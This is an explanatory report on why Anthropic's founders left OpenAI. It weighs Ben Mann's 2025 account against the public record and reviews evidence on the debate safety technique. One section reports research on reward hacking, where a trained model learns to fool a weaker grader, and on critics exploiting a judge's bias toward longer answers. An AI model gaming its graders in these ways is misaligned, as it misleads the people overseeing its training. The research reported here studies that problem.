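# Ben Mann's 2025 account of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

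## Who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and what was said at the time?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was founded by people who left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, between December 2020 and early 2021. The two companies are now direct rivals. Benjamin Mann, one of those who left, told the interview show *Lenny's Podcast* in July 2025 that they went because safety "wasn't the top priority" at OpenAI (transcript, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, 2025). That reason does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of the departures or in Anthropic's announcement of its launch.

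### OpenAI up to 2020

When OpenAI started in December 2015, its founders announced a non-profit research company that would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was research director, and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Donors pledged $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The founders also wrote that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly", and that the world would need a leading lab able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. OpenAI's stated mission became to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

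People on every side of this story say they care about safety, but they mean different things by it. Sometimes they mean research, such as work on alignment (making an AI system pursue what people intend) or interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). Sometimes they mean decisions about what to release, to whom and how soon, and sometimes they mean whether a lab's leaders deserve trust with a dangerous technology. Someone could rate OpenAI's alignment research highly and still distrust its release decisions or its leaders.

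The plan to live on donations and spend little did not last. Fortune (2019) explained that OpenAI paid market rates for computing, while many rival labs sat inside companies with huge cloud businesses and did not. Musk, the biggest early donor, cut back his commitment and left the board in early 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Returns to investors and employees were capped, at 100 times the money put in for the first round. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. All investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came before their financial stake.

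OpenAI LP then employed around 100 people in capabilities, safety and policy. Its leaders wrote that for now they would do the most good by working only on new AI technology, "not commercial products". They hoped to create safe AGI first and then work out how to make a return.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. In exchange, OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and agreed to develop supercomputing technology with it (OpenAI, 2019). In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text and can then write its own. The company soon began selling access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. It called this its first commercial product. OpenAI had gone from "not commercial products" to selling one in little more than a year, without having built safe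 AGI.

### The people who left

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", whom it did not name. Much of what the public learned about them at the time came from *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from AI. Jack Clark and Chris Olah had announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reported that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Mann had left. According to LinkedIn profiles that another commenter had checked, Daniela Amodei (Dario's sister) left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February.

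This evidence is weak because it is second-hand and accurate to the month at best, and a LinkedIn date may mark someone's last day on the payroll rather than the day they decided to leave. But the evidence does fit the date Anthropic later gave for its founding, the beginning of 2021.

The job titles also come from several sources. OpenAI itself gave Dario Amodei's title. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* and Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, both list Daniela Amodei as vice president of safety and policy. The best available sources for four others are NeuronFeed's short profiles, *Tom Brown*, *Sam McCandlish*, *Jared Kaplan* and *Chris Olah*, and for Clark, a table on the website Penchan. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) gives the current jobs of everyone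 except Mann.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Exit | Post at Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Announced 29 December 2020 | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 | President and board chair |
| Tom Brown | Lead engineer on GPT-3 | By early 2021 | Chief compute officer |
| Jack Clark | Head of the policy team | Announced around the same time as Dario Amodei's | Head of the Anthropic Institute |
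| Jared Kaplan | Research on scaling laws | By January 2021 | Chief science officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Research lead, scaling laws | 2020 | Chief architect |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | Announced around the same time as Dario Amodei's | Interpretability research lead |
| Benjamin Mann | Research and engineering on GPT-3 | By early 2021 | Co-lead of Anthropic Labs |

Scaling laws describe how a language model predictably improves as its builders add size, data and computing power. They were a large part of the reason for building a model as big as GPT-3, the technology OpenAI had started to sell. Dario Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish and Mann had built GPT-3 or done the research behind it, so the departures were not a split between safety staff and engineers.

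Anthropic had seven or eight founders, depending on whether Mann is counted. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote. The two Amodeis and "our five other co-founders" decide how to cast that vote, and Mann is not one of them. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported a footnote in which the company wrote that Mann is "often referred to as a co-founder" and has been there since the founding in January 2021, but that its other references to co-founders leave him out. Dario Amodei had also spoken of seven co-founders at an event in 2024. But Anthropic had called Mann a cofounder only twelve days before the filing, when it opened an office in Singapore, and a spokesperson said afterwards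 that it was still fair to call him one. Whether Mann is called a co-founder hardly matters to the question of why people left OpenAI, because he was in the group from the start.

Askell, Joseph and Henighan joined Anthropic without the founder's title. Askell, a philosopher, had been a research scientist on OpenAI's policy team, according to *Anthropic* in the directory LLMpeople. These three bring the list to eleven names, which matches AI Business's count of the Amodeis and at least nine others. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) gave a slightly higher count of around twelve former OpenAI researchers besides the founders it had already named. OpenAI had about 100 people in March 2019. Even if it had grown a good deal since, a dozen people this senior was a serious loss.

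Some people who left in the same weeks went elsewhere, perhaps for other reasons. Jacob Jackson left to work on his own project, Same Energy. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, also announced that he had left OpenAI, and he later founded a separate nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Meanwhile, Jan Leike had recently joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team.

One LessWrong commenter wrote that the exits of Dario Amodei, Clark and Olah made OpenAI look worse for AI risk, and that the biggest remaining uncertainty was what Christiano and his team would do. After the news that Christiano was leaving, another wondered what alignment research OpenAI had left, and someone answered by pointing to Leike. So outsiders suspected a quarrel about safety within weeks, before either company had said there was one. But they were guessing from who had left, and Christiano's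 exit is hard to read that way, since he left around the same time and did not go to Anthropic.

### Benjamin Mann

Mann said on the podcast that after reading *Superintelligence* around 2016, he decided immediately that he had to join OpenAI, "so I did". In the book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that it will be very hard to make a highly capable AI share human values. The Org's directory entry, *Benjamin Mann*, lists a computer science degree from Columbia in 2011, a startup of his own, a job as a senior software engineer at Google and another at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of very advanced AI. If the entry is right, he had worked among people worried about AI risk before he had any disagreement with OpenAI.

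Mann gave no date for his arrival at OpenAI. He remembered it "at the time" as a tiny lab where Musk was present and Altman mostly was not, which sounds like the period before Musk left the board in February 2018. But he may have been describing the lab when he first heard of it. He also recalled giving demonstrations to Microsoft to help raise a billion dollars, which is a firmer clue. If he meant the investment that OpenAI announced in July 2019, he was on the staff by then.

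Mann's main work at OpenAI was GPT-3. He described himself as "one of the first authors" of the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which lists him second, after Brown. He also transferred the model to Microsoft's systems so that Microsoft could run it in Azure, its cloud service. He therefore worked on both research and product during the months when OpenAI turned a research result into something it could sell.

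At Anthropic he has moved between product and safety work. In 2025 the podcast's host introduced him as tech lead for product engineering and said he spent most of his time on alignment. Dina reported that by October 2026 he was running Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm, with Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger.

### What OpenAI said in December 2020

The public record of the split begins with a blog post, *Organizational update from OpenAI*, in which OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. OpenAI described "a year of dramatic change and growth" and listed GPT-3 and the API among its achievements. It credited Amodei with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research alongside Sutskever. He and his colleagues had told OpenAI that the new project they were planning "will probably focus less on product development and more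 on research".

In the post, Altman said he was "incredibly thankful", wished Amodei "and his co-founders" all the best and looked forward to working with them for years to come. OpenAI also quoted Amodei's remarks to coworkers at a staff meeting earlier that month. He thanked Altman, said he was proud of the work they had done together, and added, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity".

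There is no mention of a dispute, over safety or anything else. I think most people who have seen a company announce a senior departure would read little into that.

Companies and the people leaving them rarely mention quarrels in departure announcements, so Amodei's kind words don't show whether the parting was friendly or bitter.

OpenAI's post describes only one difference between the new project and OpenAI, the balance between research and products, and attributes that description to the people leaving. OpenAI also reorganized at the time. Mira Murati became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, in a change meant to bring research, product and safety closer together. Altman said that the company's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety", had never been stronger, and that making AI safer was a priority for the whole company and a key part of Murati's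 new job.

Murati then said that OpenAI would gain experience with safe deployment by putting its models into products people already use and creating new ones. It would also keep publishing research independent of its immediate product goals. On this view, selling a model is one way to learn how to make it safe. Someone who rejected that view and thought OpenAI was moving too fast toward products would have a complaint about both products and safety. The post's contrast between research and products therefore neither rules out nor establishes a disagreement over safety.

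### What Anthropic said in May 2021

Those who had left said little publicly for the next five months. In a tweet on 28 May 2021, cited in the EA Forum's entry on Anthropic, Daniela Amodei introduced the company as "an AI safety and research company". The same day Anthropic (2021) announced it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment, and the other backers included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

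Safety here mostly means research. Anthropic planned to make large AI models more reliable, develop tools for interpreting them, and build human feedback more tightly into their training and deployment. Dario Amodei said the company wanted to build more capable systems and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people", and that it expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term". The focus on research matches what OpenAI had relayed in December. Amodei's statement did not rule out selling AI products later.

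In the announcement, Anthropic listed its team's earlier research, with GPT-3 first and scaling laws further down, but never mentioned OpenAI, where they had done that work. A reader who didn't already know about the split would not have learned of it from the announcement.

Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, reported in the Financial Times that Anthropic's founders had broken away after disagreements over OpenAI's direction following the Microsoft investment, amid tension between research and commercial interests. They called Dario Amodei OpenAI's former head of AI safety, although his title when he left was vice president of research. A few days later, Tech Brew linked Anthropic's aims to the harmful biases that models like GPT-3 pick up from the internet. It noted that OpenAI was also working on safety, by adding human reviewers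 and building a system to monitor how customers used its model. In the spring of 2021, then, the published explanation for the split was commercial direction, but it came from reporters, and neither company had publicly endorsed it.

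## What did Mann say in 2025, and does it fit the record?

Mann gave his reason on *Lenny's Podcast* in July 2025, more than four years after the departures. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked what Mann had seen at OpenAI that made the group decide to go and do their own thing.

Mann began his answer by recalling Altman talking about three tribes at OpenAI (safety, research and startup) that "needed to be kept in check with each other", according to the machine-made transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*. This struck Mann as "the wrong way to approach things", because OpenAI's mission was to make the arrival of AGI safe and good for humanity. He didn't elaborate, but he seems to have meant that if safety is the mission, it can't also be one faction's cause, with two other factions there to hold it back.

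That is a reasonable complaint. Altman could answer that a company full of safety researchers, ambitious scientists and startup people will have factions whatever its mission, and that somebody has to stop any one of them from running the company. By December 2020 Altman was also calling safety a priority for the whole company, which is close to the attitude Mann thought it should have had all along.

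Mann's memory has some outside support. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that Altman had written about "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff, which fits the period Mann describes. But Mann could have read the article, and the email doesn't settle whether Altman wanted the groups to hold each other in check, which is what Mann objected to.

Mann then said that there was a lot of tension inside the company and that "when push came to shove" the group felt safety wasn't the top priority. He gave no specific example, such as a model OpenAI released too early, a safety project it left short of computing power or a promise it broke. A moment later he referred to "those kinds of actions", though he hadn't described any.

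Later in the interview, Mann explained that Anthropic had built a prototype app that let Claude operate a consumer's computer, couldn't make it safe enough, and released only a version for developers. An outsider can look up that decision and argue about it, but Mann gave no comparable example from OpenAI. Dario Amodei's notes are more specific. Tech Brew reported that his top safety demand during the 2019 Microsoft deal was a clause committing OpenAI to help any rival that came closer to building safe AGI first.

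Mann was fair to his former colleagues at OpenAI. He granted that ranking safety lower would make sense to someone who thought the problem would be easy, safety work would have little impact, or the chance of disaster was tiny. Mann himself put the chance of an extremely bad outcome between 0 and 10 percent and thought things would most likely go well, so he didn't need to be much more pessimistic than his colleagues to disagree with them. He compared the risk to a 1 percent chance of dying on your next flight, which would make most people hesitate to board.

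He also argued that each extra person working on safety research counts for a lot, because by his estimate there were fewer than a thousand of them in the world, while the industry was spending about $300 billion a year on equipment and buildings. He thought making AI safe was probably neither hopeless nor automatic, which is the situation where extra work matters most.

This is a good argument for working on safety but a weaker one for leaving OpenAI, because a safety researcher who changes companies doesn't add to the total, and OpenAI loses one. The argument supports leaving only if the group expected to get more done elsewhere. Mann suggested as much when he said they wanted an organization that could be at the frontier, meaning one with the most capable models of its time, and do fundamental research while putting safety ahead of everything else. He didn't say what had stopped them from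 doing that research at OpenAI.

Mann's other long interview of 2025 was No Priors' *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025). Its published description and chapter list cover Claude 4, training methods and safety policy, and add nothing about the departures.

### Checking the details

Mann described the group that left as "basically the leads of all safety teams at OpenAI". This is partly right. Daniela Amodei ran safety and policy, Olah led interpretability research and Clark led the policy team. But Christiano, who led his own alignment team, left at about the same time and didn't go to Anthropic. And half of the eight founders, including Mann, came from GPT-3 and scaling research. It would be fairer to say that the group included most of the safety leads and several of the people who had built OpenAI's best model.

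The show notes in Lenny's Newsletter, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, go further, wrongly advertising the inside story of leaving "with the entire safety team". In April 2021, the host of the podcast AXRP (2021) introduced Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, as "currently a researcher at OpenAI". Leike had just arrived there to lead alignment work. Mann didn't use the phrase in his answer, so the mistake looks like the publisher's.

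Mann said he had done "a bunch of demos" to help raise a billion dollars from Microsoft, and this broadly fits the record. According to *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao, a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle in April 2019 to show Bill Gates an enlarged version of GPT-2. Gates had been the one holdout on the deal, and the demonstration swayed him just enough. Whether or not Mann was on that trip, demonstrations of a language model did help to raise the money. Mann didn't say which model he had demonstrated, but he had mentioned GPT-3 just before, so a listener could easily conclude that he meant GPT-3. That can't be right, because Microsoft invested in July 2019 and OpenAI didn't introduce GPT-3 until May 2020.

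Mann recalled that "Elon was there," but he didn't give a start date, and the claim can't be checked without one. His explanation of the split doesn't depend on it.

### Is debate working now?

Mann said that leaving had "panned out", and his main example was a safety method called debate. He said they had tried it a lot at OpenAI, when the models weren't good enough, and had "basically no results", but that now "that exact technique is working".

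*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other. The method is meant for a time when AI does work that people can't check themselves. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

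In theory, if both sides play perfectly, the method lets the judge get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes problems that seem far too hard for the judge to check alone. In practice, debaters make mistakes, and judges get tired and have favorites.

OpenAI's researchers tested the idea on people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes work from the second half of 2019 on how someone who isn't an expert could get correct answers out of people who are. The researchers kept improving the rules, but in 2020 they ran into a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater knows that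 something is wrong but can't point to it, and the judge can't tell that debater from one who is bluffing.

Mann's "no results" is about right for language models but too harsh for the work as a whole. The experiments with people did produce a result, although a discouraging one. His "we" is also imprecise, because the people who did most of OpenAI's work on debate did not found Anthropic. Amodei co-wrote the original proposal, but Geoffrey Irving, its first author, left for DeepMind in 2019, Christiano left separately, and Barnes stayed at OpenAI for a while. Anthropic did take up debate later, and *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* shows that one of its researchers was still working on it in 2023.

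Mann cited no experiment when he said that debate was working, and he may have had unpublished results in mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), published a month before the interview, reported encouraging results. In the study, 68 people, half of them skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after watching two copies of GPT-4o debate them over three rounds. Participants could ask the debaters questions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When people heard from a single AI adviser instead, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

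That comparison makes debate look slightly better than it is, because the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. The seven-point rise over people's own first verdicts is better evidence, and that gain is useful but not dramatic.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that most of them knew little about. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no real difference. The judges had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is not far above chance. Pooling several judges' verdicts, with some weighted more than others, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

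With weaker AI models as judges, the same researchers got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These results matter because training a model takes far more verdicts than people can give, so companies want AI judges.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. In three pairs, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher than when they heard only from the proposer, mostly because they stopped approving wrong answers. In the other two, scores didn't change. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked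 the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Five pairs is a small sample, but the explanation makes sense, since a critic who knows no more than the judge can add little.

They also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and the back-and forth afterwards added nothing measurable. The part that helped was closer to a second opinion than to the long contest the 2018 proposal describes.

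The strongest evidence for Mann's claim comes from a training experiment. When a weaker model grades a stronger one during training, the stronger one tends to learn to fool the grader, so its grades rise while its answers get worse, a problem called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model this way on math problems, with and without a critic arguing that its solutions were wrong, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell without the critic, but reached 74.7% and stayed near there much longer with it. Training on the true answers, which debate is supposed to do without, reached 77.3%.

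When the researchers set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was swayed by length. They fixed this by limiting critics to 150 words, and they think that without a limit like this, the critic will probably learn to fool the judge.

Mann's claim therefore looks better supported at the end of 2026 than it did when he made it, although "that exact technique" is still too strong. Debate works under certain conditions, often in a simpler form than the original, and no one in these studies has shown that it can handle the hidden errors that the human judges failed to catch in 2020. Debate's success is also poor evidence that leaving OpenAI was worthwhile. The idea came from OpenAI, the most important result came from Google DeepMind, and the improvement came from better models, which would have arrived wherever Mann worked.

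### Safety and good products

Mann also said that safety had turned out to help Anthropic's business. At first the founders thought they would have to choose between safety and keeping up with competitors. Then people liked Claude 3 Opus for its character. Mann credited that character to alignment research by Askell and others on how a model should handle difficult conversations and refuse a request without shutting the person down.

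His other example was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The model answers a request, checks the answer against the principles and rewrites it if it falls short. Anthropic then trains the model to give the improved answer the first time. Mann said customers can read the principles and decide whether they trust the model.

Mann had an obvious interest in saying this because he was building products for the company that sells Claude, but it is still plausible. A model that understands what people mean, and not only what they literally ask for, is both safer and more useful. But safety and usefulness don't always go together, and the cases where they conflict test a company's priorities. In Mann's own story about the computer-use app, Anthropic gave up a product for safety.

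His view in 2025 is also close to what OpenAI was saying when he left. Murati argued in December 2020 that putting models into products was a way to learn how to make them safe. Mann said he had started Anthropic's product team and had to convince "the whole company" that it needed a product. So either he changed his mind after leaving, or selling AI was never what bothered him about OpenAI.

### Did the founders speed up the race themselves?

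Some critics who share the founders' fears about AI think the founders made the problem worse. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Hao, he wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. He and three other future founders, Kaplan, Brown and McCandlish, then published the scaling laws, and Brown and Mann were the first two names on the GPT-3 paper. In the critics' view, these papers showed every competitor that bigger models work and roughly how to build them. DeepMind put more resources into language models after GPT-3, and researchers at Facebook (now Meta) pressed their bosses to do the same. The founders then started another company to compete at the frontier.

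People at OpenAI favored scaling fast because they thought that someone else would soon do it anyway, and that whoever was ahead would have time to make the models safe before releasing them. Critics reply that Google invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, but didn't fully commit to the technology until ChatGPT's release forced it to. That is a good reason to doubt that someone else would have done it soon, though a delay of a few years would not have stopped the technology from coming.

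The hope of having time before release failed sooner, when OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, within weeks of introducing it. Mann could have cited this as an obvious example of push coming to shove. But he was the person who moved GPT-3 onto Microsoft's systems, and in the interview he listed that among his accomplishments with no sign of regret.

Mann may still have been right about OpenAI's priorities, since people can help build something, dislike what their company does with it, and leave. But the record makes it hard to see the split as cautious people leaving reckless ones.

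Mann didn't address these critics on the podcast, but he did argue for building and selling powerful models. He said Anthropic wants "the best models" so that it can study their dangers in the laboratory before those dangers appear in the real world. Without products, he said, it would lack the revenue to pay for safety research and the influence to shape policy.

The need for strong models is the better of the two arguments. Nobody can study how a model deceives people if it is too weak to do it, and debate also had to wait for better models. That justifies having a frontier model to experiment on, but not publishing the recipe in 2020, and the argument gets weaker if each new model pushes rivals to move faster. OpenAI's leaders made much the same argument about revenue in 2019, when they set up a for-profit arm because their mission would cost billions. If Mann accepts that argument for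 Anthropic, he can't object to OpenAI's need for money as such. His complaint has to be about what OpenAI did to get the money, and his account leaves that out.

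## Do Dario Amodei and the other founders give the same reasons?

The founders' reasons only partly match. Dario Amodei shares Mann's view that OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. But in 2026 he said that disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave, and that he decided to go because he didn't trust the people running the company. He first put it that way after three years of interviews, and his sister Daniela still doesn't describe the decision in those terms.

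### Amodei's answers from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei at a conference why he had left OpenAI. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports his answer. He said a group inside OpenAI had believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues. They thought models would keep getting better, with almost no limit, as their builders added computing power. They also thought that computing power alone would not teach a model good values, so someone had to work on alignment or safety too. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together," he said. Fortune's editors introduced this as his "concerns with OpenAI", but his answer contained almost no complaint.

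By November 2024 Amodei was less guarded. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he rejected two popular explanations. He called it "false" that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal, though he said there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do it. He also denied that they objected to commercialization, pointing out that they had built GPT-3 and he had helped sell it. He said the real question was how to do these things in a cautious and honest way that earned people's trust, so that safety would be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". The remark seems clearly to imply that people at OpenAI used safety as a recruiting slogan, though he didn't accuse anyone there directly.

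These denials don't fit the press accounts. Waters and Kruppa reported in 2021 that the founders had disagreed with OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, still wrote that they left partly because OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much over safety. Amodei knows his own motives better than a reporter does, but he also had more reason to play down this motive. By 2024 Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so he could hardly say that a careful lab should refuse such money. His distinction is still sensible, because someone can want a deal with Microsoft and fight hard over its terms.

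Amodei then told Fridman why the group expected to do more good outside OpenAI than inside it, which Mann did not explain. He called it "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision" and said it was better to leave with people you trust and build a company that works the way you think it should. He argued that if that company does well, competitors will copy its good habits, and more readily than a boss gives in to an employee. He calls this a race to the top. One of his examples is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which he said had a lot in common with Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI.

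Amodei's theory of influence is reasonable, but he explained it four years after he left OpenAI, when Anthropic had already succeeded. Competitors also copy whatever makes money. They had copied GPT-3 too, and that was not the kind of race he meant.

Amodei came closest to Mann's account in early 2025, a few months before Mann's interview. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the group "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". He meant both research on making models predictable and controllable and the question of how people and governments would use them. He said the group had several reasons for feeling this way, but that he wouldn't go into them.

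In the same answer, he dropped half of his 2023 explanation by saying that OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted that bigger models would keep improving. That must be right, since they had given him 50 to 60 percent of the company's computing power to build GPT-3, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. A belief in scaling therefore can't explain why the founders had to leave a company that was also pursuing it, though it can explain why they liked working together.

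Big Technology published that profile in July 2025, the month of Mann's interview, and in it Amodei talked about the leaders themselves. He had led the development of OpenAI's models, but other people decided when to release them, whom to hire or fire, and how the company presented itself to the public. "Many of those things," he said, "are not things that you control just by training the models." He added that if you work for someone "whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person", then "you're just contributing to something bad". He was speaking of company leaders in general, while explaining why he had left OpenAI.

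Amodei gave his bluntest account in June 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him what had really happened. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the long version of the interview, he said that there are "many valid disagreements to be had on safety" and that the group had some with OpenAI, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". He pointed out that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. The problem, he said, is when you feel that someone's values are not what they claim, and when you see "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". The shorter cut that Bloomberg released a week earlier, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), leaves out those last words but includes the rest of the accusation.

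Business Today (2026) quoted him on not wanting to argue with people he didn't trust, but left that out when it summed up his reasons as concerns about AI safety and governance.

Amodei could have become harsher because he felt freer to speak, or because the two companies had become enemies. A good deal of evidence supports the second explanation. In March 2026, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported in a Wall Street Journal article, also run by To Vima, that he had called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff. He wrote it after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, which was then in a dispute with Anthropic. They also reported that people inside Anthropic call the company the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Anthropic markets itself as trustworthy, so it benefits when its chief executive says he couldn't trust a competitor.

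But Amodei had talked about trust before 2026, in all of these interviews except the one at the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2023 he said the founders trusted each other, and in 2024 he imagined an employee who suspects that the bosses are dishonest, adding "Who knows? Maybe you're right, maybe you're not". The Journal also reported that Altman made promises in 2018 that Amodei felt contradicted each other. So the distrust is probably as old as he says, and the rivalry explains why he now talks about it openly. It is harder to know whether distrust outweighed everything else in 2020, because he said so only in 2025 and 2026.

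### What he wrote before he left

Amodei wrote long memos at OpenAI. According to the Journal, he wrote one in his final weeks there that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, such as OpenAI, hope to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He wrote that the ideal was a mix of 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Big Technology had mentioned a memo on "M" and "P" companies the year before the Journal did, and said that some colleagues found his documents inspiring while others found them heavy-handed.

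The memo is better evidence than any of the interviews, because Dario Amodei wrote it before he had a rival company to defend. It is also about commerce, which he later said was not the reason he left. That later statement could still be true, since he told Fridman that he had no objection to selling AI as such, and a lab that is one-quarter market would still sell it. But he thought a lab should be mostly a public-good company and regarded OpenAI as a market company, which is a disagreement about commercialization in the ordinary sense. The memo also fits the plan for less product work that the departing group described to OpenAI that December.

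The Journal didn't report any accusation of dishonesty in the memo. That is only weak evidence that Amodei had no such accusation to make, since few people would put one in a company document while negotiating their departure.

Amodei's formula also partly resembles the balance of tribes that Mann disliked. Like Altman, Amodei wanted to keep the business side, and he gave it a quarter, but the two men disagreed about which side should usually win.

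Amodei's private notes from OpenAI support this. He wanted the Microsoft deal to include a clause about helping a rival that was closer to safe AGI, which is an example of a dispute about "exactly how we do the deal." An investor could lose nearly everything if such a promise ever applied, so a lab's willingness to insist on one is a good test of whether it is sincere about putting humanity first. A disagreement over commercial terms can therefore turn into one about sincerity.

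The Journal reports a similar episode from 2017, when Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. OpenAI soon dropped the idea. Hagey and Jin reconstructed the episode from interviews years later, so the details may have become more dramatic in the retelling. If the account is roughly right, Amodei doubted his colleagues' judgment two years before Microsoft invested.

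### Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark

Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations, according to the Journal, but she says much less about the break than her brother does. When she gave a talk at Stanford's business school, a student asked why the two of them had left OpenAI (McDowell, 2026). She said that the founders were "running towards something, versus running away from something". They wanted an organization with safety and responsibility at the forefront, she said, and it was easier to create one outside OpenAI. Later she recalled that working there had made them think, "Ooh, it's not quite this."

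Daniela Amodei's description of the break is kind but doesn't explain much. Most people who start a company are running towards something. Her only explanation for why the founders couldn't get there at OpenAI, which had the same stated mission, is the word "easier". What she said is compatible with both Mann's reason and her brother's.

Her talk is more useful on how the founders knew each other. She had known Kaplan and Olah for about 15 years. Brown and McCandlish had been roommates, and McCandlish had worked with Kaplan at Stanford. She and Dario had also managed the other five co-founders at OpenAI, most of whom had reported to both of them. These ties help explain how so many senior people could leave almost at once, but they also mean that the founders' accounts are not independent. If several founders say they distrusted Altman, some may have formed that opinion from what their managers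 told them about him.

Clark described a more mundane problem, exhaustion. He told Big Technology that the group spent half its time trying to persuade other people and only the other half working. He surely didn't mean the figure literally, but the complaint is believable, and it supports Amodei's point that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive. OpenAI's leaders could reply that colleagues who hear an argument for months and still aren't convinced may have understood it and disagreed.

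Clark also explained why the people who built GPT-3 were among the most worried about it. He said Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work". People who expect a model to become as smart as a person will worry about safety earlier than colleagues who expect it to stall. So the two beliefs Amodei listed in 2023 were connected, and his group could want to build faster and still be more afraid of the result.

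### Where they differ from Mann

| | Mann (2025) | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
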